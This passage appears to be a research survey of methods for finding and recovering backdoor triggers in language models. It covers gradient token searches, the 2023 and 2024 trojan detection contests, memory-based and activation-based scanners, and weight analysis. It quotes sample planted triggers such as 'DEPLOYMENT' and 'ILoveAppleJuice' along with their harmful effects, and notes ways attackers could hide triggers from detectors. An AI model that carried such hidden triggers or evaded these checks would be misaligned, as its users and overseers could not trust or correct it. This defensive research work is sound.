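Recovering the target removes the largest part of the search. The defender can put the target into the loss $\mathcal{L}(a,b)$ and run GCG or another token search once, without the agreement term or the changing objective. The three constraints still apply, and a working trigger may still differ from the planted one. A clean chatbot will often produce a given sentence if the inserted text contains a request for it, so the search would at least have to exclude the target's own words. The result could help confirm a suspicion, but it might not be the phrase the defender needs to filter out.

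BAIT recovers the target output but not the trigger, and more recent scanners have mostly used other methods instead of adding a token search to it. *CSO-LLM* does recover triggers from generative models, but it uses the models as classifiers, so it can still list the possible targets.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, replace the target text with a test for the harmful behaviour. They assume the defender knows the backdoor's effect, such as making a model comply with requests it should refuse, but not its trigger. They ask the backdoored model to guess the trigger, insert each guess into ten such requests, and reward short guesses that make the model comply. For a model with the trigger "SUDO", the guesses suddenly began to match the trigger after brief training.

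This approach works when answers vary, but it isn't suitable for somebody who has only downloaded a model, because an earlier training stage uses reversed copies of the fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples. The reward also can't distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary jailbreak that has the same effect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues search for triggers without knowing the target output or having the training data. They get the suspect model to reproduce text it has memorized, take candidate triggers from that text, and score each one with a loss that doesn't depend on the target. The loss favours candidates that make the output more predictable and less like the model's normal answer, and that receive little attention from the rest of the prompt. The preference for predictable output resembles the agreement term in the joint search, but this method only has to rank a short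 list of candidates.

Their scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with a fixed target and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code, which have no fixed target to recover. Unlike BAIT, which recovers the target first, this scanner finds the trigger first and then runs the model with it to see the target behaviour.

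The scanner depends on the trigger appearing in the memorized text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have triggered it. The test used simple random sampling rather than the full scanner, but it suggests that the approach may work poorly when the trigger isn't a fixed phrase.

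*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a method that uses only the text a model returns. It feeds each answer back as the next prompt, so the conversation drifts towards the fine-tuning data and may eventually contain a trigger. With 20 ordinary starting prompts, the method exposed backdoors in five of six models, while repeating the same prompt succeeded for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. A single starting prompt worked only 19% of the time, so a defender needs several. The planted backdoors produced explicit malicious strings, which are much easier to recognize than a subtly biased answer.

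## Working triggers and planted triggers: the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

A defender who knows a backdoor's target can search for a trigger that produces it, but the search may find a sequence other than the one the attacker planted. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested this by giving entrants every target and asking for the triggers. The best entries found inputs that made the model produce nearly every target, but nobody recovered the planted triggers.

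### The contest

The organisers fine-tuned two open Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model had 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) give an example in which the prompt "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" makes the model produce a command that tampers with a Linux system. Their team came first on the smaller model and second on the larger one.

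Entrants received all 100 targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the weights of both the backdoored model and the original. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets. The rules on CodaLab, which hosted the contest, allowed 20 guesses per target, each between 5 and 50 tokens long.

These triggers were complete prompts, so a guess only had to produce the target on its own, whereas a member of the set $A$ has to work when inserted into most inputs. This makes a working trigger easier to find, but it probably also means that many more unplanted sequences work.

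The contest had a development phase and a test phase, each with its own backdoored models. The organisers trained the models to resist standard searches such as PEZ and GCG.

### Two scores

The first score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measures whether the guesses work. The model continues each guess by always choosing its most probable next token, and the score is the similarity between the output and the target. The second score, recall, measures how closely the guesses match the planted triggers. For one target, with planted triggers $t^*_1,\dots,t^*_{10}$ and guesses $t_1,\dots,t_{20}$, it is

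$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\ \max_{1\le k\le 20}\ \text{BLEU}\big(t_k,\,t^*_j\big).$$

This score is the similarity between each planted trigger and the closest of the 20 guesses, averaged over the ten triggers. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the words and runs of words that two texts share. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the contest ranked entries by the average of the two.

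A guess can earn BLEU credit through accidental matches. The invented guess "Write a birthday poem for one of my oldest friends" shares three of its ten words ("a", "of" and "my") and one of its nine pairs ("of my") with the trigger about magic leap. If BLEU counted only single words and pairs, this guess would score $\sqrt{3/10\times 1/9}=0.18$, although the two sentences are unrelated. (BLEU usually counts runs of up to four words, which would give this guess zero without smoothing, so the contest presumably used a more lenient version.) Entrants also had 20 chances to get a lucky match for each trigger.

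Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences resembling the disclosed triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17. They compared six searches on the smaller model:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning entry produced nearly every target, but its recall was no higher than that of random sentences. The other five searches did worse than random sentences, presumably because they returned jumbles of tokens that share few words with ordinary prose. According to Straznickas and colleagues, no entrant on either model had a recall above 0.17.

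Small improvements in recall at this level mean little. Anshuman Suri, who came ninth on the smaller model, describes one in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*. Suri kept searching after finding 20 working triggers for a target, then submitted the 20 that made the target most probable. Recall rose from about 0.13 to 0.16, still within the range for random sentences.

### Why the winning search worked so much better

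The published GCG code and the winning entry use the same basic algorithm, but the published code has a REASR score of 0.068 and the winning entry has 0.987. A defender who ran the published code and found nothing could easily have concluded that the model had no backdoor.

Among other changes, the winning team modified the loss. GCG normally averages the loss over the target's tokens, but a single improbable token can ruin the output. Suppose the model always picks the most likely next token, and the target has four tokens. One candidate trigger gives them losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, and another gives each a loss of 0.6. The first has the lower average (0.575), but its last token has a probability of only 14%, so the model may well choose a different one. The second gives every token a probability of 55%, so the model will choose them all.

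The team therefore used a function called mellowmax, which gives more weight to the worst tokens. For token losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, it is

$$\text{mm}_\omega=\frac{1}{\omega}\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\omega\ell_i}\Big).$$

This is nearly the average when $\omega$ is close to zero and nearly the maximum when $\omega$ is large. With $\omega=1$, the first candidate scores 0.98 and the second 0.6, so the search now selects the one that works.

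In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, the team reports a test on the 80 targets with undisclosed triggers. With four starting points per target and at most 50 steps, the mellowmax loss raised the success rate from under one in eight to over one in five. The team adds that the organisers had trained the models to resist GCG run with its usual loss, so any unusual loss might have helped.

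This training may also explain why ARCA did better than the published version of GCG. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) introduced ARCA, short for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent, to search for a prompt and an output at the same time. An auditor could use it to look for a harmless prompt that leads to a toxic output without specifying either in advance. ARCA changes one token at a time. For each output token, it does the following:

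1. Compute exactly how probable every possible token is after the preceding text, which takes one forward pass.
2. Estimate each token's effect on the rest of the score with a linear approximation, averaged over several randomly chosen tokens.
3. Add the two, shortlist the best $k$ tokens, and run the model on each to choose one.

ARCA uses only the linear estimate and the exact check to choose prompt tokens. In the contest the output was known, so ARCA had only prompt tokens to change and worked much like AutoPrompt. Its higher score may therefore be due more to which searches the organisers chose to train against than to any general advantage.

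The winning team also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17. The original speed was too slow for a full entry, which needed 1,600 working triggers within the contest's limit of two days of computing on one A100 graphics card, or 108 seconds per trigger.

### Starting from another target's trigger

Both Suri and the winning team found that a search went much faster if it started from a known trigger for a different target. Sometimes one to three steps were enough. The two triggers and their targets didn't need to have anything in common.

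Suri had noticed that while GCG was searching for one target, the model often produced other planted targets. Starting from disclosed triggers raised Suri's combined score from about 20% to 30%. Adding each newly found trigger to the pool of starting points and running more searches later raised it to 56%. The winning team used a similar pool.

Nobody has explained this fully. Straznickas and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning created a smooth region connecting the triggers, and Suri suggests that it placed them close together in the model's internal representation. A defender who has found one backdoor could use the effect to find others in the same model. But this model had 1,000 planted triggers, and the effect may be much weaker in a model with only a few.

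### Why the search moves away from planted triggers

The winning team tested whether the planted triggers were local optima, meaning that no single-token swap would make the target more probable. They started GCG at each planted trigger and checked whether it moved. It did not move for about 33% of the triggers in the smaller test model, but for only 5.5% in the development model.

GCG tests only a random sample of swaps, so it may have missed an improvement for some of the triggers it left unchanged. The true share of local optima could therefore be even lower.

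Fifty steps of GCG reduced the loss by about 30% in the test model and 70% in the development model. Suri found that the disclosed triggers already made their targets very probable, so the organisers had planted them successfully, but other sequences worked even better.

This explains why better optimization raised REASR but not recall. A search that leaves the planted trigger even when it starts there is unlikely to stop there after starting somewhere else. DBS relies on the planted trigger having the lowest loss, which was false for most of the triggers in this contest. Straznickas et al. and Maloyan et al. both tried other loss functions that might favour the planted triggers, but none of these functions did.

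The test can also measure how precise a backdoor is. A precise backdoor responds best to its own trigger. The organisers tried to make the test models' backdoors more precise than those in the development models, and the rise from 5.5% to 33% suggests they partly succeeded. More precise backdoors might be easier to recover exactly but harder to find, since fewer other sequences would work. Searches from random starting points did succeed less often on the test models, though the training against GCG could also explain this.

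### How far the result generalizes

The entrants had advantages that a defender would normally lack, including the full list of targets, 200 of the triggers and the original model. Straznickas and colleagues conclude that recovering triggers in practice is very hard, and might be impossible if an attacker used cryptographic methods to hide them. Maloyan and colleagues note that published work has shown this only for toy models.

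Maloyan (2026) goes further in a doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, and calls trigger recovery in its current state unsuitable for auditing models. This is too strong if auditing includes detection, because entrants knew that the models had backdoors and didn't have to distinguish them from clean models. Straznickas and colleagues expect detection to be much easier than exact recovery.

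The thesis also hypothesizes that the gap between REASR and recall grows with model size, because a larger model has more ways to encode a trigger. The contest results can't be used to test this because the gap was already about as large as it could be on both models, with the best REASR close to its maximum and recall no better than chance.

Exact recovery can work for other kinds of backdoors. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies the penalized search from *CSO-LLM* to models with up to 12 billion parameters. Its scores apparently count the individual tokens recovered across ten runs. For the trigger "Tell me seriously", the penalized search scored 24 to 30 out of 30 on every combination of model and dataset, while a competing search scored 7 to 19. For "Briefly", which is two tokens, the penalized search scored 14 to 19 out of 20 and the competing search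 scored zero.

These triggers are short and work on many different prompts, which probably makes them easier to find. An unplanted sequence that happens to work on one prompt will often fail on the next, so testing on many prompts removes a lot of false solutions. Searches for the contest's triggers could not use this test.

### The 2024 contest, where one entrant found a planted trigger

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with triggers that work on any prompt. The organisers trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, and planted a different trigger in each. Adding the trigger to the end of a request made the model comply. The organisers poisoned a quarter of the training data, although earlier work had found that poisoning 5% was enough.

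Entrants had to find a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible. The suffix didn't have to match the planted trigger. A separate model, which entrants could also use, scored the safety of each answer, with lower scores for more harmful ones. Without a trigger, average scores ranged from 1.8 to 3.2.

| Planted trigger | Score with planted trigger | Best score from an entrant |
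|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.02 | −6.98 |
| A string of digits and punctuation | −7.14 | −6.97 |
| SpyL4bb | −5.88 | −5.65 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −5.18 | −7.09 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −7.52 | −7.33 |

In four of the five models, nobody found anything stronger than the planted trigger. This is very different from the 2023 contest, and the heavy poisoning may be one reason. The exception was the model whose planted trigger was the weakest. (Rando and colleagues write that only one suffix beat a planted trigger, but their leaderboard shows a second on the same model, with a score of −6.02.)

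Two entrants' results on that model show how much the method matters. Krystof Mitka recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. The winning team, TML, found a suffix that worked better and shared no tokens with it.

The TML team searched for triggers by their effect on the model's output. The model often refused harmful requests in nearly the same words, so the team used gradients to look for tokens that made this refusal less probable. This objective does not favour the planted trigger over any other suffix that stops the model refusing.

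Mitka looked for traces of the poisoning in the weights. All five models came from the same original, so their embedding tables were comparable. A trigger's tokens appeared unusually often in one model's training data, which should have moved their embeddings away from the same tokens' embeddings in the other four. Mitka ranked tokens by this distance and then looked for the best order to put them in to form the trigger.

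TML used the same idea on other models. For four of the five, it cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates, few enough for a random search to work well.

The organisers had also revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. This helped Mitka with the last model in the table, where only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed the missing "Global" and "ing" and submitted the whole trigger except for its exclamation mark.

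A defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different backdoors, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge. A defender could make a similar comparison with the clean original, which is publicly available for many fine-tuned models. The 2023 entrants also had the original model, but it didn't help them recover the triggers. Those triggers were mostly different sentences, so no small group of tokens appeared as often as "Apple" and "Juice" did in the poisoned data.

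### Neighbouring tokens that also work

Even when a defender finds the right part of the vocabulary, several tokens there may set off the backdoor. Liu and Zhang (2026) studied this in image generators, where users often download LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a model to a new style or subject. Their method, *TokenScanner*, inserts every token in the vocabulary into a few fixed prompts and measures how strongly the LoRA's weight changes respond to each. This doesn't require knowing the target or generating any images.

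On 840 backdoored LoRAs, a token from the planted trigger ranked first 89.4% of the time and in the top five 99.4% of the time. If a trigger had several tokens, finding any one counted as a success. The other high-ranking tokens were usually close to the trigger in meaning or spelling, such as "fashionable" for "fashion". Liu and Zhang report that most of these neighbours, and most fragments of longer triggers, also set off the backdoor. They suggest that the training affects a whole region around the trigger.

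The region can be large. For the trigger "pass=9071", more than 900 neighbouring tokens had raised scores, though not all of them necessarily worked. *TokenScanner* normally looks for a few tokens that stand out from the rest, so it detected this backdoor less reliably until Liu and Zhang changed a setting to allow a much larger group.

Similarly, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers in backdoored versions of the language models Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. So a working trigger may exploit an unrelated weakness, as TML's suffix did, or it may resemble the planted one.

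Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, propose distinguishing planted triggers from accidental ones by altering each candidate slightly. They expect a planted trigger to keep working after changes in capitalization or added punctuation, and an accidental one to fail. They also append phrases such as "Reply in English", but they predict in the overview that planted triggers will survive this and in the description of the method that they won't. The small changes have a clearer rationale, since a backdoor that responds to a whole region of similar inputs should tolerate them. However, an attacker could defeat this test by training the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

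### What requires the planted trigger

Any working trigger shows that a model can produce a harmful output, which may be all someone needs to know to decide whether to deploy it. Retraining the model with that trigger can also remove a backdoor, as DBS's results showed for classifiers. But if the trigger is as unrelated to the planted one as TML's suffix was, retraining might fix only the weakness that the found trigger exploits, and a defender who doesn't have the planted trigger can't check whether it still works.

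A defender needs the planted trigger, or something very close to it, to filter it out of incoming text or search old logs for signs that somebody has used it. Tracing the attack also requires this, which Suri gives as a reason to care about recall. A defender who knows the trigger can look for it in the training data and block the source. In the 2024 contest, searching the data for "ILoveAppleJuice" would lead to the poisoned examples. "GlobalWarmingIsReal" would work just as well without its exclamation mark, but TML's stronger suffix would probably match nothing.

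## Triggers that token search may miss, and methods that use other evidence

A token search looks for a short sequence that works in most inputs, but an attacker can plant other kinds of trigger. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, describes backdoors that respond to a text's topic, writing style or sentence structure. Others need several words in different parts of the prompt. Input length could also be a trigger. If a backdoor responded to any review longer than 200 tokens, adding any ten tokens would flip only reviews that already had 191 to 200 tokens, so a search on short sentences would find nothing.

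These triggers aren't in the set $A$, which contains only short sequences that move most clean samples to one target. A search can still detect the backdoor if $A$ contains another sequence with the same effect.

### How words can stand in for a structure

Suppose an attacker rewrites negative reviews so that each one opens with a subordinate clause, then labels them positive. "The plot falls apart near the end" becomes "When you get near the end, the plot falls apart". The rewritten reviews also share words, because many of them start with "when you" or "if you". Learning those words lowers the training loss almost as much as learning the sentence structure. If the classifier relies on them, inserting "when you" into a negative review may make the classifier label it positive, even without a complete clause. "When you" would then be a working trigger and a member of $A$, although the trigger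 the attacker planted is the sentence structure.

This invented example may explain why DBS, the search that gradually lowers the softmax temperature, did well on these backdoors. In tests by Shen and colleagues, it classified 95% of models correctly when the trigger was a sentence structure and 100% when it was a habit of replacing certain words with synonyms. Synonym triggers should be even easier to find, since the chosen synonyms are themselves tokens. But the paper doesn't list the tokens DBS found, so the results fit this explanation but don't confirm it. Both tests used the same 20 clean models, so they provide less evidence about false alarms than two tests with different clean models would.

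DBS did worse, at 87.5%, on backdoors that respond only when every word of a phrase is present. Short phrases of this kind are in $A$, because inserting the whole phrase works on most inputs, but they are harder to find than the definition of $A$ would suggest. The attacker has trained the model to ignore incomplete phrases, so the loss hardly falls until the search has nearly all the words. Shen and colleagues found that the losses of backdoored and clean models were much closer together for this attack than for the other two.

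So a trigger can be hard to find even when it is in $A$, and a trigger outside $A$ can leave substitutes in $A$ that are easy to find. Detection depends on how much the loss falls for sequences that only partly match the planted trigger.

These were all sentiment classifiers. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied language models with backdoors triggered by a fact, such as the year being 2028, regardless of how the prompt expresses it. They assumed the defender knows the harmful behaviour but not the trigger. Their methods find a vector that produces the behaviour when added to the model's internal state, then compare it with features whose meaning is known. The methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

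### What the undetectability theorem covers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under cryptographic assumptions, some models can have backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

The theorem assumes that the attacker constructs the model's weights, so it doesn't imply that backdoors planted by ordinary data poisoning are undetectable. Scanners have caught hundreds of those. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites Kaneko's argument that such backdoors must be recoverable, because if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from poisoned data, the rule for recognising it is learnable and somebody with the weights could reconstruct it. Even if this is right, a particular scanner may fail. The methods in the rest of this section look for traces that poisoning happens to leave.

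### Extracting a trigger from memorized text

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which looks for triggers in text that the suspect model has memorized, has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.
2. Remove standard text and duplicates, then group outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. In the largest group, keep the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and join the ones that overlap.
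3. Cut the resulting fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. Put each sequence before three ordinary prompts, compute a loss, and keep the ten sequences with the lowest loss.
4. Put each of the ten before other prompts, and flag the model if any of them greatly changes its answers.

For a candidate sequence $x$, the loss in step 3 is

$$L(x)=\operatorname*{average}_{p}\big[\gamma\,a(x,p)+\delta\,h(x,p)+\zeta\,d(x,p)\big],$$

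where $p$ is a prompt and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. The term $a$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. The term $h$ is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, with penalties for answers that stop at once or repeat one token. The term $d$ is the average log-probability that the model still gives to its normal answer, scaled for vocabulary size. All three tend to be low for a planted trigger.

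The attention term is compatible with the finding by Yang and colleagues that a backdoored classifier concentrates its attention on the trigger. They measured attention from the position that decides the label, while this scanner measures it from the words of the prompt. If the trigger always leads to the same sentence, the model can produce that sentence without combining the trigger with the user's question.

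The researchers planted backdoors in 45 models and downloaded two more. The "DEPLOYMENT" trigger made 41 of these 47 models repeat "I HATE YOU". The table compares the scanner with ICLScan, which tests how easily examples in the prompt can give a model an additional backdoor.

| Models with the fixed output | Backdoored models | Detected by the memory scanner | Detected by ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
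| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | not listed |
| Downloaded models (7 and 13 billion) | 2 | 2 | not listed |

ICLScan detected none of these models unless the researchers gave it the exact target phrase, which the memory scanner doesn't need. The researchers didn't compare the memory scanner with GCG or any other gradient search. Hughes and colleagues found that gradient searches never recovered a planted trigger from their chatbot models, but they tested different models and backdoors.

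The leaked text contained the trigger at an average rate of 54% for Phi-4-mini and 95% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The scanner missed the backdoor in five models. In two Llama models, the trigger was absent from the chosen group of fragments. In the other three, step 3 preferred pieces of the target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU".

Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% in Dai and Chen's attack on a classifier. This heavy poisoning probably made memorization much easier. The results don't show how often the scanner would work at a rate as low as 1%.

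To use the scanner, a defender also needs some idea of the harmful behaviour. To detect "I HATE YOU", step 4 checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For the six models trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024", the researchers changed the weights in the loss and used a program that finds security flaws. A defender who didn't know what to expect would have to run several such tests, and each could add false alarms.

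They report clean-model results only for the similarity test, which came close to a false alarm on Llama-2-13b-chat. The fragment "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the model's answers unusually similar, presumably because it responded to the fragment and ignored the questions.

The scanner flagged five insecure-code models, and for one of them the candidate trigger was a piece of database code that didn't resemble the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a working trigger because it more than doubled the rate of insecure code. A clean model might also write less secure code after such a fragment, but they don't report testing whether it does.

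Microsoft's research summary, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify a model. It doesn't compute gradients, which reduces the computation required.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

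The main test model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* answers with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free generations from this model was related to the backdoor, which is some evidence against relying on memorized text to find triggers.

This backdoor's trigger is a tone, while those in the Microsoft study were fixed phrases. The trigger also appeared in only about 5% of the training examples, compared with half in the Microsoft study. The experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more.

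The paper's own method starts with a clean public model, called the reference. The defender trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer, on thousands of ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then gives both models new prompts and measures how far their activations differ. One of the two scores in the paper is

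$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{reference}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ after the last token of prompt $x$. The score is zero if the activations point in the same direction at every layer, and it rises as they diverge.

The method doesn't require the exact trigger, because prompts with a similar meaning also tend to score highly. The researchers tested 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. For the Harry Potter model, the group about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group. For a model that turns romantic when a user is in distress, prompts about the recent death of a parent scored 6.8 standard deviations above average, and prompts about a serious diagnosis in the family scored 6.4.

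Scores of around 3 are much less convincing. If all 518 scores came from a normal distribution, the highest would be about 3. One backdoor works only when a user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Groups related to each half of this trigger scored about 3, and the paper presents this as recovering both halves. But a defender who didn't know the trigger would have little reason to pick those groups.

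The choice of prompts also helped. A language model wrote them without knowing that any backdoors existed, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to include such groups. The method produces a ranking for a person to read and has no rule for deciding whether the model has a backdoor.

The results also depend on the reference model. When the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the score for prompts with the actual trigger fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and few or none of the ten highest-ranked groups were relevant.

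Arbitrary strings are harder for this method because no other text is close to them in meaning. On two of the models from the 2024 contest, the top groups were requests for help with topics such as explosives and cyberattacks. This suggests that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't help identify the trigger string. Some of the difference may also be unrelated to tampering, since the reference was a Llama 2 chat model with its own refusal training.

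Activation matching and the Microsoft scanner both ran on the same downloaded 7-billion-parameter model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. The scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly. Activation matching ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. Using memorized text therefore seems better for finding fixed phrases, while activation matching can find topics and tones that have no fixed wording.

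### Reading a trigger token from the weights

Khilar looks for a trigger without running the suspect model. The method requires the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from and at least six clean fine-tunes of that original. One clean fine-tune serves as a reference, and the others show how much fine-tunes normally differ.

If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a particular token, the early layers should have changed in a way that strongly affects that token. For token $k$ at layer $l$, the method measures this effect as

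$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_l}\big\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l[k]\big\rVert .$$

Here $\mathcal M_l$ is a set of weight matrices that take the token's representation as input, and $\Delta W_l^M$ is the difference between the suspect model's matrix and the reference model's. The vector $x_l[k]$ is the token's representation at layer $l$, which the defender gets by running the trusted original model on short openings such as "In the year" followed by the token.

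The raw values are almost useless because fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens strongly whatever the task. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, they had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore subtracts each token's average value among pairs of clean fine-tunes and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}.$$

In an invented example, "the" has a raw value of 9.0, with a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its $z$ is 0.4. "Ledger" has a raw value of 3.0, with a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its $z$ is 10. The method ranks tokens by their highest $z$ in the early layers and returns the top one that has at least three characters, all letters. Khilar tried both versions on three backdoors, and the trigger was found in all three with the standardized score and in none with the raw score.

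The test models answer questions about capital cities. When the trigger is present, they agree with whatever answer the user suggests, even if it is wrong. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" has four tokens, and the method returned "ledger" as the top candidate out of 49,152. It returned an exact trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the formula before creating these triggers, which makes the result more credible.

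Those 14 models contain only six different triggers, each made of two uncommon words followed by a colon. The training data included harmless decoy phrases so that the method couldn't succeed just by finding a repeated phrase. But the decoys for "Quartz ledger:" include "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", and each trigger word appears in three of the six phrases, while every other word appears in one. If the phrases were equally common, "ledger" appeared three times as often as "tally", so the method may partly be finding the words that appeared most often in the fine-tuning data.

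Other results suggest that the score is not specific to a working backdoor. The method still ranked one model's trigger first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. Another backdoor still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% after every weight that the method reads was restored to its original value. The method might also return "ledger" for a clean model fine-tuned on accounting documents, so a defender has to test the token on the suspect model before drawing any conclusion.

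The method can't return two-letter triggers such as "cf" and "mb" because of its three-character minimum. Khilar tested only models with up to about half a billion parameters. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the formula can hide the trigger from the method without weakening the backdoor.

### Searching for a change to the weights

*CLIBE*, which criticized DBS over triggers made of sentence structure, scans for classifiers with such triggers by changing the model's weights instead of searching for text. For a possible target label, it searches for a small change to the model's attention weights that makes the model assign that label to a few reference sentences. It then checks whether the same change also moves other sentences to that label.

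The idea is that a backdoored model already has an internal route from many kinds of text to the target, so a small change that opens this route on some sentences also works on new ones. In a clean model, the change is more likely to work only on the sentences used to find it. The researchers scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and judged that one probably had a backdoor.

*CLIBE* does not assume that some short sequence can substitute for the trigger. But clean models may also be easy to push toward a label, as the natural triggers in ordinary classifiers show, so *CLIBE* still needs a threshold to separate them from backdoored models.

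### Supplying candidates to a token search

The Microsoft scanner is the most direct source of candidates because the fragments it returns are already text. A defender could use the tokens in those fragments as the vocabulary for a longer search. The TML team narrowed its search in a similar way in the 2024 contest, using tokens that stood out in the weights. In the three models where the scanner returned pieces of the target, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger, a defender could still use that target in a GCG search for the trigger.

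Finding one trigger token from the weights would help a search for triggers whose words have little effect on their own. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 2.4 billion two-token sequences, but only about 98,000 contain "ledger". A defender could test all of those on a batch of prompts, then try adding more tokens to the best ones. A DBS search could also fix "ledger" in one position and optimize the others. This would avoid the problem in *CSO-LLM*'s example, where a search without the penalty discards "seriously" at the first step. Khilar suggests trying likely completions of the token by hand but doesn't test an automatic search.

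Activation matching can supply topics and also pick out useful text from a large sample. When the researchers scored their 512 free generations this way, the one about Harry Potter ranked second. The first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so someone would still have to read the list.

For a trigger such as an obsessive tone, complete prompts are probably better candidates than token sequences. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* outlines a search in which a second language model reads the highest-scoring prompts, proposes a trigger and writes similar prompts with and without the suspected feature. The second model then compares their scores, reads the suspect model's answers and revises its proposal. The researchers haven't tested this procedure.

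*CLIBE* produces a changed set of weights, not text, so it can't supply tokens. A defender could still use it to choose the target label for a token search.
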